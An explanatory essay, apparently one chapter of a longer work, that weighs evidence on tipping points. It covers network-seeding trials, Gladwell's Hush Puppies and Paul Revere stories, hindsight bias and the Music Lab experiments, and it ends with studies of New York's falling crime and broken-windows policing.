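The threshold that Airoldi and Christakis describe in these results is the share of households beyond which covering more adds no detectable benefit, and it differed by outcome. A village can reach that share without having tipped. No village used its best-connected people as starters, so the trial supports a cheap way of finding somewhat better-connected people but does not show whether the most popular people would have done better still.

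### A few more random starters

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, question whether it is worth finding the best starters. They show that, in some common models of contagion, slightly more starters chosen at random can spread something further than the best possible smaller group.

The reasoning is the same as for a starter with several ties inside the cascade window, with extra starters taking the place of extra ties. If something can spread through a connected cluster containing 30 percent of the population, the chance that at least one of n random starters is in it is

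1 − 0.7^n

which is 83 percent for five starters and 97 percent for ten. Once one starter is in the cluster, the change can reach all of it, and a better-connected starter would add little. Weak advertising removed the hub's advantage in Rossman and Fisher's simulations for the same reason.

The argument holds only under several conditions. One contact must be enough to pass the change on, because scattered starters cannot reinforce one another as a close-knit group can. The network must also contain a large cluster of connected people that starters are likely to reach, and the change must have enough time to spread through it, because a well-chosen starter can still spread it faster. Finally, adding starters must be cheap, as it is with a text message but not with a 22-month course of home visits.

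Villages in the larger Honduran trial had about 57 participating households on average, so a saving of 7.4 percentage points is about four households. On the outcomes where friend selection did better, a health agency that ignored friendships could have made up the difference by visiting about four more households per village. Since asking people to name a friend costs almost nothing, the agency might still prefer to ask.

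### The case for influentials

The best experimental evidence that some people are especially good at starting the spread of information comes from India. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson asked villagers to name people who would be good at spreading news. In 521 villages in Haryana, either these "gossips" or randomly chosen people received information about monthly vaccination camps. The number of children vaccinated each month was 22 percent higher in the villages where gossips received the information. In a separate trial in Karnataka, gossips spread word of a prize draw further than random villagers or respected elders did.

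Villagers evidently know which of their neighbors are good at spreading news. These gossips were well placed to pass it through chains of contacts, and they were not simply the people with the most friends or the highest standing. They may also have been more talkative or more willing to help, which a count of their social ties would miss. This is good evidence that it can matter who starts spreading information, and a 22 percent gain is useful in a vaccination campaign. But the gain is in how well information spreads, and there is no evidence that the villages crossed a threshold.

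In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) found that doctors were more likely to start prescribing a new drug if colleagues in their professional network already did, even after accounting for the drug company's marketing. Colleagues who prescribed a lot of the drug had more influence than those who prescribed little. Doctors who considered themselves opinion leaders responded less to their colleagues. The study was observational, but it suggests that experience with a product makes someone persuasive, a factor the Watts and Dodds simulations left out.

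In *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, Aral and Walker (2012) tested whether influential people are also easy to influence. They used a Facebook app that sent automatic messages about its users' activity to randomly chosen friends, so they could compare friends who received a message with friends who did not. People whose messages persuaded others tended to be harder to persuade themselves. This supports Watts and Dodds's doubt that influentials carry a change in its early stages. But Aral and Walker also found that influential people were connected to one another, and thought that those with influential friends might be important in spreading the app. The influential people in this study are those whose messages persuaded their friends, not necessarily those with the most friends.

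### Where a few people hold most of the ties

Results from outside Honduras conflict on whether it helps to start a change with well-connected people. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, list an anti-smoking programme in schools among the successes and a large HIV-prevention trial among the cases with no clear advantage. They argue that the shape of the network explains part of the conflict. If a few people have most of the ties, the people around them have few ties to one another. A popular person can then reach many people, but a change that needs reinforcement stalls because those people cannot reinforce each other.

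Hsiao and Christakis simulated a random network of 100 people with seven ties each on average. They made the ten best-connected people adopt, and let others adopt once 15 percent of their contacts had. Everyone eventually adopted. When they concentrated the same number of ties on a few people, adoption stopped at just over half of the network. Adoption fell much less when the starters were chosen at random. In the equation they fitted to their simulations, however, concentrating the ties reduces the advantage of well-connected starters over random ones only when the adoption threshold is above about 12 percent, and increases it below that.

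Christakis had earlier explained the 2015 trial differently. In the World Economic Forum's *How to use social networks to improve public health* (2015), he suggested that popular people mostly know one another, so their influence circulates in an "echo chamber". In the new simulations, concentrating the ties made the best-connected people less likely to be tied to one another, and adoption was lower where that happened. The problem there is that influence reaches many people but is too seldom reinforced. *Diffusion of treatment in social networks and mass drug administration* offers some support for the importance of reinforcement. Volunteers who delivered medicines reached more households when their own friends were closely tied to one another.

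To test the idea on real people, Hsiao and Christakis returned to the 32 villages of the 2015 trial. Only nine villages per product had the best-connected people as starters, so the central comparison uses 18 networks. Chlorine redemption was lower in villages where they estimated ties were more concentrated. For multivitamins the relationship was slightly positive, mostly because of one village. They interpret chlorine as needing more reinforcement, partly because fewer people took it up, but people may also have wanted it less.

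A more serious concern is that they may have read their measure of concentration backwards. They fitted a power law to each village, in which the number of people with x ties is proportional to x^−α, and they took a larger α to mean more concentration. In that formula, a larger α makes very well-connected people rarer. Going from 10 ties to 20 divides the number of people by 4 if α is 2, and by 8 if α is 3. The simulations use a different parameter, which sets how strongly newcomers attach themselves to people who already have many ties, and raising it does concentrate the ties. If the village estimates follow the printed formula, the chlorine result is reversed, and villages with more concentrated ties did better.

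The simulations alone give a plausible reason why popular starters might succeed in one school or village and fail in another, especially with a habit that people adopt only when several friends have. They do not explain the multivitamin result. Hsiao and Christakis treat multivitamins as the easier product to spread, so the best-connected starters should have done comparatively well, yet their villages redeemed fewer tickets than villages with random starters. The trial in 176 villages cannot resolve this because it did not use the best-connected people as starters. Hsiao and Christakis suggest revisiting the anti-smoking programme, treating each classroom as a separate network, and checking whether the programme worked better where friendships were spread more evenly.

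## Why do tipping stories convince after the event?

Popular accounts of tipping points usually start from a success and look back for its beginning, whereas researchers running a field trial choose who goes first before anyone knows what will happen. Two of the best-known accounts, of the return of Hush Puppies shoes and the midnight ride of Paul Revere, come from Gladwell's first book.

### Hush Puppies

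Gladwell opens *The Tipping Point* (2000) with Hush Puppies, a brand of brushed-suede shoe whose sales had fallen to 30,000 pairs a year. Its maker, Wolverine, was thinking of dropping it. Then a stylist told two Wolverine executives that the shoes had become fashionable in downtown Manhattan's clubs and bars. Fashion designers asked to use them in their shows, and a designer in Los Angeles turned the gallery next to his store into a Hush Puppies boutique. According to the book, sales reached 430,000 pairs in 1995 and more than 1.7 million in 1996. Gladwell guesses that at most a hundred young people had been wearing the shoes downtown, and writes that they seem to have "single-handedly started an international fashion trend".

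Gladwell's evidence consists of the sales figures, the executives' recollections and the Los Angeles designer's remark that it was "total word of mouth". The figures show that sales rose very fast, but not why. He does not identify the young people, so nobody can tell whether they had more friends or more influence than others their age. Buyers could also have discovered the shoes through designers' shows or the Los Angeles store, which had a 25-foot inflatable basset hound, the brand's symbol, on its roof. In Rossman and Fisher's simulations, even weak advertising made the first adopter's position almost irrelevant.

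Gladwell picked Hush Puppies because they succeeded, an error known as selecting cases by their outcome. He didn't compare them with other unfashionable brands that a few stylish young people wore in those years and that never reached the shopping malls. Suppose small groups of young New Yorkers took up 100 old brands and one became a national hit. Anyone who studies the hit will find stylish young people at the start, yet a brand with such fans had only a 1 in 100 chance of becoming one. If brands without such fans had the same chance, the fans made no difference, and studying the hit alone would not show this.

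Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, describe a rare documented failure. MCA Records invested $2.2 million in singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months.

In a 2008 interview with *Fast Company*, quoted in Adweek's *Is the Tipping Point Real?*, Watts complained that Gladwell's supporters start with a trend such as Hush Puppies and "go backward until they've identified the people who did it first". The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, compared this habit to Whig history, in which historians treat the past as progress towards the present.

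### Two riders

On the night of 18 April 1775, Paul Revere and William Dawes left Boston by different routes to warn that British troops were coming. Militias from the towns on Revere's route turned out in large numbers the next day. Dawes carried the same message, but few men came from some places near his route, such as Waltham. Gladwell attributes the difference to whom the riders knew. He calls Revere a Connector, meaning someone who knows unusually many people, and says Revere therefore knew which doors to knock on. Gladwell thinks Dawes probably had an ordinary circle of friends and so didn't know whom to alert.

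This case is better evidence than Hush Puppies because it includes a failure. Gladwell relies on the historian David Hackett Fischer's *Paul Revere's Ride* (1994), which also traces how the alarm reached individual towns. But Revere and Dawes differed in more than their acquaintances. They passed through different towns, and Revere had made preparations. He had ridden to Lexington two days earlier, and on his way back he had arranged for lanterns in a Boston church to signal the troops' route to allies in Charlestown, so some people on his side of the river were already waiting for news. Fischer also describes the alarm as a collective effort by many riders. Revere's fame is a poor guide to his effect because it owes much to Henry Wadsworth Longfellow's 1860 poem, which leaves Dawes out.

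A fair comparison would include well-connected riders whose warnings failed and ordinary riders whose warnings succeeded. With only two riders, chance alone could easily produce the result. If acquaintances made no difference and every rider had a 50 percent chance of rousing the countryside, the well-connected rider would succeed and the ordinary one would fail in one out of four pairs.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson examined this kind of reasoning in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), using the example of two drunk drivers who run a red light. One collides with a car coming from the right, while the other meets no car and drives on. Someone who looks for the one factor that differs will conclude that the other car caused the accident, and will dismiss the drink and the red light because they were present in both cases. Comparing two cases this way works only if a cause always produces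 its effect, causes do not act in combination, and the researcher has listed every factor that matters. None of these conditions is likely to hold for riders or shoes.

### Knowing how it ended

People who know how something turned out tend to judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who don't know. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34 percent on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Another group, who read falsely that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who did not know the outcome.

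Fischhoff's students also judged facts in the account to be more relevant when they fitted the reported outcome. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but the bias remained. He and Ruth Beyth asked people to make predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

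Readers of *The Tipping Point* learn almost at once that Hush Puppies became a hit, which makes the clubs of downtown Manhattan look like a cause of their success. In 1994, someone who knew only that a few young people were buying old suede shoes in resale shops would have had little reason to expect sales to grow more than fiftyfold in two years.

### Ready to tip

Watts argues in *Everything Is Obvious* (2011) that common sense can explain almost any outcome, and its opposite, equally well. He borrows a demonstration from Lazarsfeld, who in 1949 reviewed a large study of American soldiers in the Second World War. Lazarsfeld listed several supposed findings, such as that men from the countryside were in better spirits in the army than men from cities, before revealing that the study had found the reverse. Either result is easy to explain, since the hardship of country life could have prepared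 men for the army, but city men were used to crowds and to taking orders.

Watts also criticises circular explanations. People who explain why the *Mona Lisa* is the world's most famous painting usually list features such as its smile and hazy background. They have no independent reason to think these features bring fame, so their explanation amounts to saying that the painting is famous for being like the *Mona Lisa*.

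Tipping-point explanations easily become circular. Gladwell writes of Hush Puppies that "the shoes passed a certain point in popularity and they tipped". If the only sign of that point is that sales then took off, the sentence only restates that sales rose. Watts's alternative can become circular too. The blog post *Duncan Watts' research is challenging the theory* quotes him as saying, "If society is ready to embrace a trend, almost anyone can start one". He adds that if society isn't ready, almost no one can. If "ready" means only that the trend later spread, no evidence could count against this claim.

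Watts and Dodds avoid the problem in their simulations because they define the easily influenced cluster by people's thresholds and ties, which exist before the cascade begins. Nobody had measured the thresholds or ties of the people who bought the shoes in 1994.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun 1995 to see whether Hush Puppies would succeed again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a small music market several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them young Americans. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free.

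The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", whose members also saw how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each visitor. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

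Success was more unequal when people could see the counts. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. Salganik and Watts give a range of 0.28 to 0.42 for the eight worlds in the first experiment and 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. The independent group in the second experiment had a coefficient of 0.19.

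Success also became harder to predict. For each song, the researchers calculated the average gap in its share of downloads between any two worlds. If a song took 2 percent of downloads in one world and 6 percent in another, the gap was 4 percentage points. In both experiments, the gaps between worlds were larger than those between random halves of the independent group. They were about 50 percent larger in the second experiment than in the first, but this increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

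The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker because more than one thing changed. Visitors to the eight worlds had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50 percent chance in the second. Some may have clicked on it because it was at the top of the list, regardless of what other people thought of it. Salganik and colleagues report that the share of female participants also changed, from 36 percent in the first experiment to 74 percent in the second. Random assignment protects only the comparisons within each experiment.

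Quality still mattered. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 article for the *New York Times*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, Salganik and Watts found similar inequality but less unpredictability. These participants each listened to about twice as many songs, which may have kept good songs from being overlooked.

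Music critics could have used the melody of "Lockdown" to explain both why the song came first in one world and why it came 40th in another. Salganik and colleagues argue that when people see one another's choices, they appear to agree more about what is good, so "the characteristics of success will seem predictable in retrospect".

But the experiment also supports Gladwell's claim that small causes can have large effects. The worlds began with the same songs and, apart from chance, the same kinds of people. The extra differences between them must have grown from small early differences in downloads, which later visitors amplified by following the counts. (In a later experiment with falsified counts, the best songs tended to recover, so early luck did not decide everything.)

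This kind of amplification does not require a threshold. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, each time putting it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If the first draw is red, the expected final share of red is two-thirds, and if it is blue, one-third. The first draw makes a lasting difference, yet there is no critical share at which the process changes. Salganik and colleagues did not test whether songs took off after passing a certain number of downloads, so their results are evidence of positive feedback but not of a tipping point.

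### How much anyone can know beforehand

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, asked how well anyone could predict success before it begins. Watts was again a co-author. They collected 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015, fitted their models to the first three weeks and predicted the number of retweets in the last. They scored the predictions with

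R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A model that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Models that used only a link's content, or its content and past success, scored below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought the score close to 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. That average alone did almost as well as everything else combined. The best model improved on Bakshy and colleagues' 0.34 but still left more than half of the variation unexplained.

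Better data might explain some of the rest. To see how much chance alone would leave unexplained, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades in a network of 7 million people, where they knew who started each cascade and how infectious each item was. If all items were equally infectious, the best possible R² was about 0.93 at levels resembling Twitter. If infectiousness varied by just 15 percent between items, it fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew exactly how infectious each item was. This is probably because more infectious items start larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more. Errors in the forecaster's estimates of infectiousness also lowered R². In one set of simulations, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20 to 30 percent.

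These limits depend on the model, in which a single contact can pass an item on without reinforcement from others. R² also depends heavily on a few very large cascades, so a forecaster with a low score might still be good at picking which of two links will do better.

*Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) studied simulated networks in which people do have thresholds. Facts known beforehand explained 32 percent of the variance in cascade size in random networks, 40 percent in small-world networks and 46 percent in networks with a few very well-connected people. Even with thresholds built into the model, most of the variance remained unexplained, at least with the paper's fairly simple statistical method.

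Forecasts improve a great deal once forecasters see how a cascade begins, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking". It helps a marketer decide how to spend the rest of a budget, but it amounts to claiming that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today", so it doesn't explain what made the film or the shoe popular in the first place.

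### Gladwell's replies

Adweek reports that Gladwell responded to Watts in 2008 by saying that academic articles can only ever uncover a little piece of the bigger picture. This is a reasonable point about simulations, but it does not supply the missing comparisons. In *The Hyping Point* (2008), on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin argued that Watts's work does nothing to discredit Gladwell's main idea, since nobody had claimed that a single influential person can change the herd. But Gladwell's claim about Hush Puppies comes close to this, because it credits an international trend to a hundred people at most.

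In *Revenge of the Tipping Point* (2024), Gladwell returned to the subject with new cases, including the American opioid crisis and Medicare fraud in Miami. He gives more weight to what he calls the "overstory", the shared beliefs of a community that affect what spreads there, and to people who engineer epidemics on purpose. This shifts some of the credit from the first adopters to their surroundings, as Watts and Dodds did when they compared a cascade to a forest fire. But he still attributes much to a very small number of "superspreaders", and he again draws mostly on events already known to be striking. He was more direct about New York's falling crime rate in a talk, *The tipping point I got wrong* (2024), where he said "I was wrong".

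A story told afterwards may still be true. Coroners explain deaths after they happen, and they are often right because different causes leave different traces. Historians of Revere's ride can likewise check when each town heard the news and from whom. For Hush Puppies, the equivalent evidence would be weekly sales from each shop and interviews asking buyers where they had first seen the shoes. If, before the designers' shows, purchases had spread outward from downtown Manhattan among people who knew one another, that would support Gladwell's account of contagion, but it would not be evidence of a threshold.

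### A forecast that could fail

A forecast avoids hindsight bias, but it must be specific enough to be proved wrong. For a shoe brand, the forecaster would state who will buy the shoes, what level sales will reach by what date, and how long they will stay there. The forecaster would also identify the trend's starters by something measurable in advance, such as how many people report asking them for advice about clothes, and would make forecasts for similar brands with ordinary starters or none.

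To test for a tipping point, the forecaster would have to state the threshold as well. For example, they might predict that ownership will keep rising in cities where more than 5 percent of young adults own a pair when promotion ends, and fall back where fewer do. Cities at 4 and 6 percent should then end up with very different ownership rates, whereas their rates should stay close if the response is proportional.

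The forecast should also give a probability, because even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about a single brand. For the same reason, one correct forecast would prove little. If a forecaster gives each of 100 brands a 10 percent chance, about ten should succeed, and the forecasts should be more accurate than ones that only extrapolate from last year's sales.

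## Did small fixes to disorder tip New York's crime rate?

In *The Tipping Point*, Gladwell based his account of New York's falling crime in the 1990s on the "broken windows" theory, which the criminologist George Kelling and the political scientist James Q. Wilson put forward in *The Atlantic* in 1982. In their article, *Broken Windows*, they argued that if nobody repairs a broken window, people conclude that nobody cares, and soon all the windows are broken. Graffiti, begging and public drinking supposedly have the same effect on a neighbourhood, because law-abiding residents stay indoors or move away and would-be robbers infer that nobody will stop them.

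Kelling and Wilson had little evidence for this. They cited an experiment in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo abandoned a car in Palo Alto, California. Nobody touched it for about a week, until he damaged it himself and passers-by joined in. They also cited a trial of police foot patrols in Newark, New Jersey, which made residents feel safer but did not reduce crime. Even so, they described a threshold. They thought ignoring one drunk might do no harm, but ignoring "a score of drunks or a hundred vagrants may destroy an entire community". They advised police to look for neighbourhoods "at the tipping point", where order was breaking down but could still be restored.

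New York's transit authority spent the second half of the 1980s cleaning graffiti off its trains. William Bratton took over the transit police in 1990 and cracked down on fare evasion. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani made him police commissioner in 1994, and Bratton extended the approach to the streets. Arrests for misdemeanours, or minor offences, nearly doubled by 2000.

In his 2024 talk, Gladwell recalls reading a 1991 article by the sociologist Jonathan Crane, who argued that social problems in poor neighbourhoods spread like epidemics. Gladwell concluded that New York had suffered an epidemic of crime, which crashed when it reached a tipping point. But Crane's data were on teenage childbearing and dropping out of school.

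This account claims both that reducing disorder reduces crime and that a small reduction in disorder had a disproportionate effect because it carried the city past a threshold. The first claim can be true without the second. If cleaning 10 streets prevents one robbery and cleaning 20 prevents two, the policy works, but its effect is proportional to the number of streets cleaned, so there is no tipping point.

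### Murders since 1990

Murder is the easiest crime to track over time because few cases go unrecorded. The figures below come from the New York Police Department's *CompStat Citywide* (2025) for the 1990s and its *Seven Major Felony Offenses* (2026) for later years.

| Year | Murders |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2,262 |
| 1993 | 1,927 |
| 1998 | 629 |
| 2001 | 649 |
| 2011 | 515 |
| 2013 | 335 |
| 2017 | 292 |
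| 2019 | 319 |
| 2021 | 488 |
| 2025 | 309 |

The 2025 total was 86 percent below the 1990 peak, and Vital City's *The State of Crime in New York City, Midyear 2026* (2026) reports a further 21 percent fall in the first half of 2026.

Murders were already falling by about 5 percent a year between 1990 and 1993, before Giuliani took office, and fell by about 20 percent a year over the next five years. This faster decline is the best support for his policy in the figures. The timing fits the subway clean-up less well, because murders peaked in 1990, the year after the transit authority took its last graffiti-covered train out of service.

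### Rival explanations

Gladwell argued in *The Tipping Point* that the usual explanations, such as the end of the crack epidemic, an ageing population and a better economy, were gradual trends and could not explain such a sudden drop in crime. But several gradual changes can produce a steep fall if they coincide. Moreover, crack spread quickly from the mid-1980s, and the violence around its sale began to subside in the early 1990s.

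In *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (2004), the economist Steven Levitt attributes the whole national decline in crime to four causes: more police, more prisoners, the waning of crack, and the legalisation of abortion in the 1970s, which he thinks reduced the number of children born into circumstances that make crime more likely. He gives new police tactics little credit because crime also fell in cities that had not adopted them. In the 1990s violent crime fell by 33 to 53 percent in Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami and San Diego, and by about 56 percent in New York. In *Zero Tolerance* (1999), Judith Greene compared New York with San Diego and found similar falls in crime in the early 1990s, although San Diego's police were making fewer arrests.

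Other cities have since had declines close to New York's. Asher (2026), in *Appreciating Just How Far Murder Has Fallen in the US*, puts murder more than 80 percent below its peak in Washington, New Orleans, Detroit and Los Angeles. (Los Angeles is not a clean comparison, because it hired Bratton in 2002 to bring in the broken-windows approach.)

Crime in New York still fell further than in most cities, and for longer. In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked police figures against death records and insurance claims, and concluded that the fall was real and roughly twice as large as the national one. More imprisonment could not explain the difference, because the city's imprisonment rate fell over the period while the rest of the country's rose. Zimring credited much of the difference to policing, especially extra officers and a focus on the places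 with the most crime, but he doubted that arrests for minor offences had contributed much. He reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other causes, which is weaker evidence than a direct test.

Later research supports the view that police numbers matter. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (2022), Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues used data from 242 American cities to estimate that every 10 to 17 additional officers prevent about one homicide a year. At that rate, 5,000 more officers would prevent roughly 300 to 500 homicides a year, a large effect from a large increase in policing. Police numbers cannot be the whole explanation, however, since New York's force shrank by several thousand after 2000 while murders continued to fall.

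The evidence for an economic explanation is weak. Some parts of New York with higher unemployment had slightly sharper falls in crime, and murders dropped from 523 in 2008 to 471 in 2009, during a severe recession. Researchers still dispute the role of abortion. Foote and Goetz (2008) found an error in Donohue and Levitt's original analysis, and correcting it weakened the result considerably. Donohue and Levitt have since defended their conclusion with newer data.

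Another theory is that removing lead from petrol produced a generation with less brain damage and therefore less impulsive behaviour. *The lead-crime hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) pooled 24 studies and estimated that lower lead exposure explains between 7 and 28 percent of the fall in American homicide.

None of these explanations is firmly established. Levitt concedes that his four causes explain the rises and falls in crime during the two preceding decades much less well. But together, these explanations show how crime could fall a long way without crossing a threshold.

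### One crime for every 28 arrests

The best-known statistical case for New York's policy is *Do Police Matter?* (Sousa and Kelling 2001), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Sousa and Kelling compared 75 of the city's police precincts from 1989 to 1998, treating each as a separate city. Violent crime fell faster in precincts whose officers made more misdemeanour arrests on average. They calculated that a precinct could expect one fewer violent crime for about every 28 additional arrests.

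Harcourt and Ludwig (2006), in *Broken Windows*, tried to check this. Kelling and his co-author would not share their data, so Harcourt and Ludwig assembled the precinct records themselves. They reproduced the main result, a coefficient of −0.036, or about one fewer crime for every 28 arrests. But they argued that it could be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one.

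Suppose two precincts each normally have 1,000 violent crimes a year. In 1989 crack raises the number to 2,000 in the first and 1,200 in the second. The police respond by making 2,000 minor arrests a year in the first and 1,200 in the second. By 1998 the crack trade has collapsed, and both precincts are back to 1,000 violent crimes. The first precinct had 800 more arrests a year than the second, and its yearly violent crimes fell by 800 more. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that each additional yearly arrest had prevented one violent crime a year, even though the arrests had no effect on crime.

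The New York precincts with the largest increases in violent crime between 1984 and 1989 had the largest falls afterwards. Harcourt and Ludwig call this "Newton's Law of Crime", on the principle that what goes up must come down. Police also made the most misdemeanour arrests in the precincts where violence had been worst.

In an unadjusted comparison of precincts, violent crime fell by about 30 more between 1989 and 1998 for every 100 additional misdemeanour arrests a year. Adjusting for how violent each precinct had been in 1989 reduced the difference to about 8. Adjusting also for the earlier rise in crime and for changes in police numbers, poverty, population and housing reduced it to about 3, too small to distinguish from zero.

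Their case is a little weaker than they make it sound. They write that allowing for either the 1989 level of crime or the rise since 1984 removes more than two-thirds of the apparent effect, but in their table, allowing for the rise removes only about a quarter. The final comparison also allows for changes in vacant housing. The broken-windows theory counts vacant housing as disorder, so this may remove some of the effect they wanted to measure.

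Harcourt and Ludwig also object that the original study related changes in crime to the average level of arrests, not to changes in arrests. They give the example of two hypothetical precincts. In one, arrests fall from 150 to 50 a year and violent crimes from 500 to 300. In the other, arrests fall from 75 to 25 and violent crimes from 500 to 450. The first precinct has more arrests on average and a bigger fall in crime, so the method makes arrests appear to reduce crime. But arrests fall in both precincts, and crime falls more where arrests fall more.

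They reported no sign in the real data that precincts with larger increases in arrests had larger falls in crime, but their printed table does not match this description. All six estimates are negative, which would favour the policy, and three are statistically significant, though the one with every adjustment is almost exactly zero. The table may contain a mistake, because the relevant row is labelled as average arrests rather than the change in arrests. Their overall verdict on New York, "not proven", is safer than their claim that the data contradict the theory.

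Even a secure link between arrests and crime would not show which part of policing had worked. The case studies in *Do Police Matter?* describe commanders who used Compstat, the department's computerised crime-mapping system, to spot a rise in robberies or burglaries and respond with tactics designed for it. Precincts that made many minor arrests may also have used such targeted tactics more.

The economists Hope Corman and Naci Mocan followed the whole city month by month from 1970 to 2000 instead of comparing precincts. In *Carrots, Sticks and Broken Windows* (2005), they found that a 10 percent rise in misdemeanour arrests reduced robberies by 2.5 to 3.2 percent and car thefts by 1.6 to 2.1 percent, with no strong evidence of an effect on other crimes. Harcourt and Ludwig replied that almost anything that rose in the late 1990s will appear to explain a fall in crime in a single city. As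 a joking example, they showed that murders also fell as the New York Yankees won more championships.

### Does less disorder mean less crime?

In 1999 the sociologists Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush published a test of the link between disorder and crime. Their team drove through 196 Chicago neighbourhoods and recorded the disorder on more than 15,000 sides of streets. More disorderly places had somewhat more crime, but once they controlled for other neighbourhood characteristics, the link disappeared in four of five tests, including the one for homicide. They suggested that disorder and crime mostly share the same causes.

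The Moving to Opportunity housing experiment helps to separate the effect of disorder from the characteristics of the people who live near it. From 1994 the American government offered housing vouchers to a random selection of about 4,600 poor families in five cities so they could move to better neighbourhoods. Harcourt and Ludwig report that those who moved found much less disorder around them but did not, on balance, commit less crime. In *Looking Through Broken Windows* (2019), O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh reviewed 96 studies and found no consistent evidence that disorder makes residents more aggressive. Studies that did find an effect tended to have weaker designs.

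These results count against the idea that disorder turns residents into criminals, but they are weaker evidence on whether disorder attracts offenders to a place. Trials that change the place itself are useful for that question. *Can Policing Disorder Reduce Crime?* (Braga, Welsh and Schnell, 2015) pooled 30 tests of policing aimed at disorder and found a modest average reduction in crime of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.27 for programmes in which police worked with residents to fix problems at particular places. For aggressive enforcement against individuals, it was only 0.06 and not statistically significant. Braga and colleagues found the same contrast in a larger review in 2024.

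Police in Lowell, Massachusetts, gave extra attention to some crime hot spots and not to others. Calls to police fell by 20 percent in the hot spots that received it, according to a report that Schneier quotes in *The "Broken Windows" Theory of Crimefighting*. Cleaning up the surroundings was very effective, while misdemeanour arrests were less effective.

In a Philadelphia trial that didn't involve the police, Branas, South and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 541 vacant lots to no treatment or to different treatments, including clearing rubbish and planting grass and trees. In the poorest neighbourhoods, gun violence fell by 29 percent around the treated lots compared with the untreated ones. This is good evidence that repairing a place can reduce serious crime nearby, but the effect may have come partly from making the lots worse places to hide guns, rather than from removing signs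 that nobody cares.

Enforcement against individuals also has a poorer record in New York. A 2016 city report that Gelman quotes in *Broken broken windows policy?* found no evidence of a clear and direct link between felony crime and misdemeanour arrests or summonses for minor offences. Police had issued 1.8 million such summonses in six years.

In the winter of 2014–15, New York officers in a dispute with the mayor sharply cut back on minor arrests and summonses for about seven weeks, which created an accidental test of the policy of policing minor offenses. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that complaints of major crime fell by roughly 3 to 6 percent, the opposite of what supporters of the policy would have predicted. However, some victims may have been less willing to call the police during the dispute, and seven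 weeks is too short to show what would happen if enforcement stopped for good.

### Did crime respond out of proportion?

The studies most favourable to New York's policy do not show a threshold either. Both estimate a constant rate, with one crime prevented for every 28 arrests in one study and about 3 percent fewer robberies for every 10 percent more arrests in the other. Doubling arrests, which equals about seven successive increases of 10 percent, would reduce robberies by 17 to 21 percent on Corman and Mocan's figures, but robberies fell by 62 percent between 1993 and 2000. A tipping point could explain the rest, but so could police hiring, the end of crack and the other rival causes.

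A threshold would require crime to be strongly contagious, with a response slope above 1. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman looked for contagion in *Crime and Social Interactions* (1996). If people decide independently whether to commit crimes, similar cities should have similar crime rates, but if people copy one another, small differences should grow. Glaeser and his colleagues found signs of strong social influence in petty crimes such as theft, less in robbery and burglary, and almost none in murder. Their method infers influence from unexplained differences between cities, so an unmeasured local cause could look like copying. Because this error would exaggerate social influence, the low figure for murder is more striking.

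The later record also does not clearly show that the drop in crime persisted. City Journal's *Policing Does Matter* points out that violent crime jumped in some parts of New York after September 2001, when police turned their attention to terrorism, and concludes that crime returns if police stop enforcing the rules. Citywide, however, murders fell from 649 in 2001 to 587 in 2002. If crime does return whenever enforcement relaxes, enforcement was holding it down and the city had not tipped. Murders also rose by 47 percent in 2020, then returned to about their 2019 level by 2025.

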